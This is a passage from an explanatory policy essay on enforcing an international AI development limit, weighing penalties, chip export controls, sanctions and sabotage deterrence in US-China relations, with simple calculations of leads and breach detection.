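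The penalties are the least settled part. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and states that refused could face economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues also expect the coalition to be able to "sufficiently suppress other AI development", which could allow much harsher measures. Each country would punish banned research within its borders under ordinary law.

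They acknowledge that the agreement would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might leak secrets. The agreement could make some kinds of authoritarian abuse easier, though they think the present course would do so more. The United States would give up its technological lead. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and that further progress in AI could make the plan less effective.

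A ceiling like the treaty's would erase the American lead, because China could keep improving until it reached the ceiling. A common limit on the speed of improvement would preserve the lead, so the United States would tend to prefer that, and China a ceiling. The council could cause a second dispute, because the draft puts two countries in charge, whereas China says it wants the UN to be the main channel.

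### Making a breach costly

In the first table for companies A and B, a penalty that was certain to follow had to exceed 2 units to deter racing. If two states face the same payoffs, but each would discover the other's breach only with probability q, the penalty must exceed 2/q, which is 4 units when q is 0.5 and 20 when q is 0.1. States with poor inspections therefore need harsher penalties than states with good ones, so harsh that they may not dare to use them.

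| Tool | Who could use it | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips | The United States and the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Months to years | Yes |
| Economic sanctions | Any important trading partner | Months to years | Yes |
| Sabotage | States with strong cyber or military forces | Hours to weeks | No |

Losing chip supplies would hurt a state because the world is adding computing power so quickly. New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the total stock grew at that rate, a state that held 10% of it and received no more chips would hold 2.5% after 18 months. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

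However, the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. A cut-off also gives the target a reason to build its own chips, and once it can, the threat is useless. The target keeps the chips it has, and better algorithms let it do more with them every year. China could not cut off American chip supplies in the same way, but it can restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for electronics and many other products. It did so in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to ABC News. An agreement is more likely to hold when each state can hurt the other's industry than when only one can.

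Economic sanctions reach further, because they can cover trade that has nothing to do with AI. They would probably work best against a small country that refused to join a treaty backed by both the United States and China. Sanctions against either of those two countries would be expensive for everyone, and the UN Security Council could not impose them because each has a veto. In September the two governments were working to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, and each would hesitate to risk that trade over a training run that might not have broken the treaty. Sanctions can fail even against a weak state. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and built many more while under UN sanctions.

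Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on a harsher threat, which is sabotage. A state that saw a rival close to overwhelming AI superiority, or close to losing control of a powerful system, would have strong reasons to intervene. It could corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the site. If every state knows this, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on which steps would follow which provocations, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

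Deterrence through the threat of sabotage is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. The threat might even persuade a state to accept inspectors, who could reassure a nervous rival that it didn't need to attack.

But a dangerous advance in AI is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic, could not say precisely how much faster its models were improving. A foreign spy agency would usually know less, so it could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage might also only delay a project, because a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere and start again. The country attacked, which might be a nuclear power, would have to decide whether sabotage on its soil was an act of war.

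Threats of sabotage may deter an open race while making it harder to verify an agreement to end it. Inspectors need a list of data centres, and a saboteur could use the same list to choose targets. A state that fears attack therefore has reason to hide its sites, bury them or scatter them among cities.

### Hold export controls, trade them or race

Americans who worry about China draw different conclusions about chip exports, depending partly on whether they think a slowdown is possible at all.

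The argument for keeping export controls is that they protect the lead a careful country would need to slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In *2028 AI leadership*, Anthropic argues that democracies owe their lead in compute to American and allied innovation and to the export controls that protect it. Anthropic gains when its rivals have fewer chips, but some of those rivals agree that the controls hold them back. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing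 power to get the same results.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a twofold to fourfold handicap amounts to a lag of about five to nine months. That is in the same range as the gaps measured in 2026, but the match doesn't prove that the controls caused them.

Controls also let a leader slow down for longer before its rival catches up. If the leader slows to a fraction f of its original speed and controls slow the rival to a fraction g, a lead of L months lasts L/(g − f) months. A leader with a three-month lead that halves its speed would stay ahead for six months without controls, or 12 if controls slowed its rival by a quarter. This is how Amodei can favour both pacing and a firm line on China.

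Turkel, of the Hudson Institute, considers export controls essential but warns that excessive controls could weaken the industries they are meant to protect, and American chipmakers do lose sales in China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the premise that whoever reaches AGI first will win and use the advantage strategically. If the premise is wrong, the United States is giving up sales for an advantage it may never get. A practical objection is that China has little reason to accept a slowdown proposed by a country that is also trying to hold it back.

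The case for trading the controls starts from that objection. If Chinese companies want chips more than anything else, the United States could hardly offer China more in exchange for inspections and a shared limit. But China could break its promise after the chips were delivered. The United States could reduce this risk by selling in small batches after each successful inspection. Or it could offer access to chips in monitored data centres outside China, which the operator could cut off, much as the draft treaty offers its members access to infrastructure. Allies would need to agree, because the Netherlands and Taiwan would have little reason to keep enforcing controls that the United States might soon trade away. The administration did the opposite in November by tightening controls before a summit, though a negotiator might do this to have more to trade later.

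Trump opposes any American slowdown. He told reporters that the country was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". People who share this view can point to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme as a warning about promises nobody can check, and can argue that a three-month lead is too short to give any of it up. They would have a good case if China would race whatever America did and if the winner could control what it built.

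It isn't safe to assume that China would refuse a limit on AI or that the United States would benefit from racing. Xi has publicly asked for cooperation on safety, and although that doesn't commit him to anything, the United States has not tested him by proposing a specific limit. A country that wins the race gains nothing if it loses control of its AI. Racing also extends the leader's advantage less than it seems to, because a rival that copies the leader speeds up too. If half of China's progress came from imitation, China would gain half a month for every extra month of progress that American companies made.
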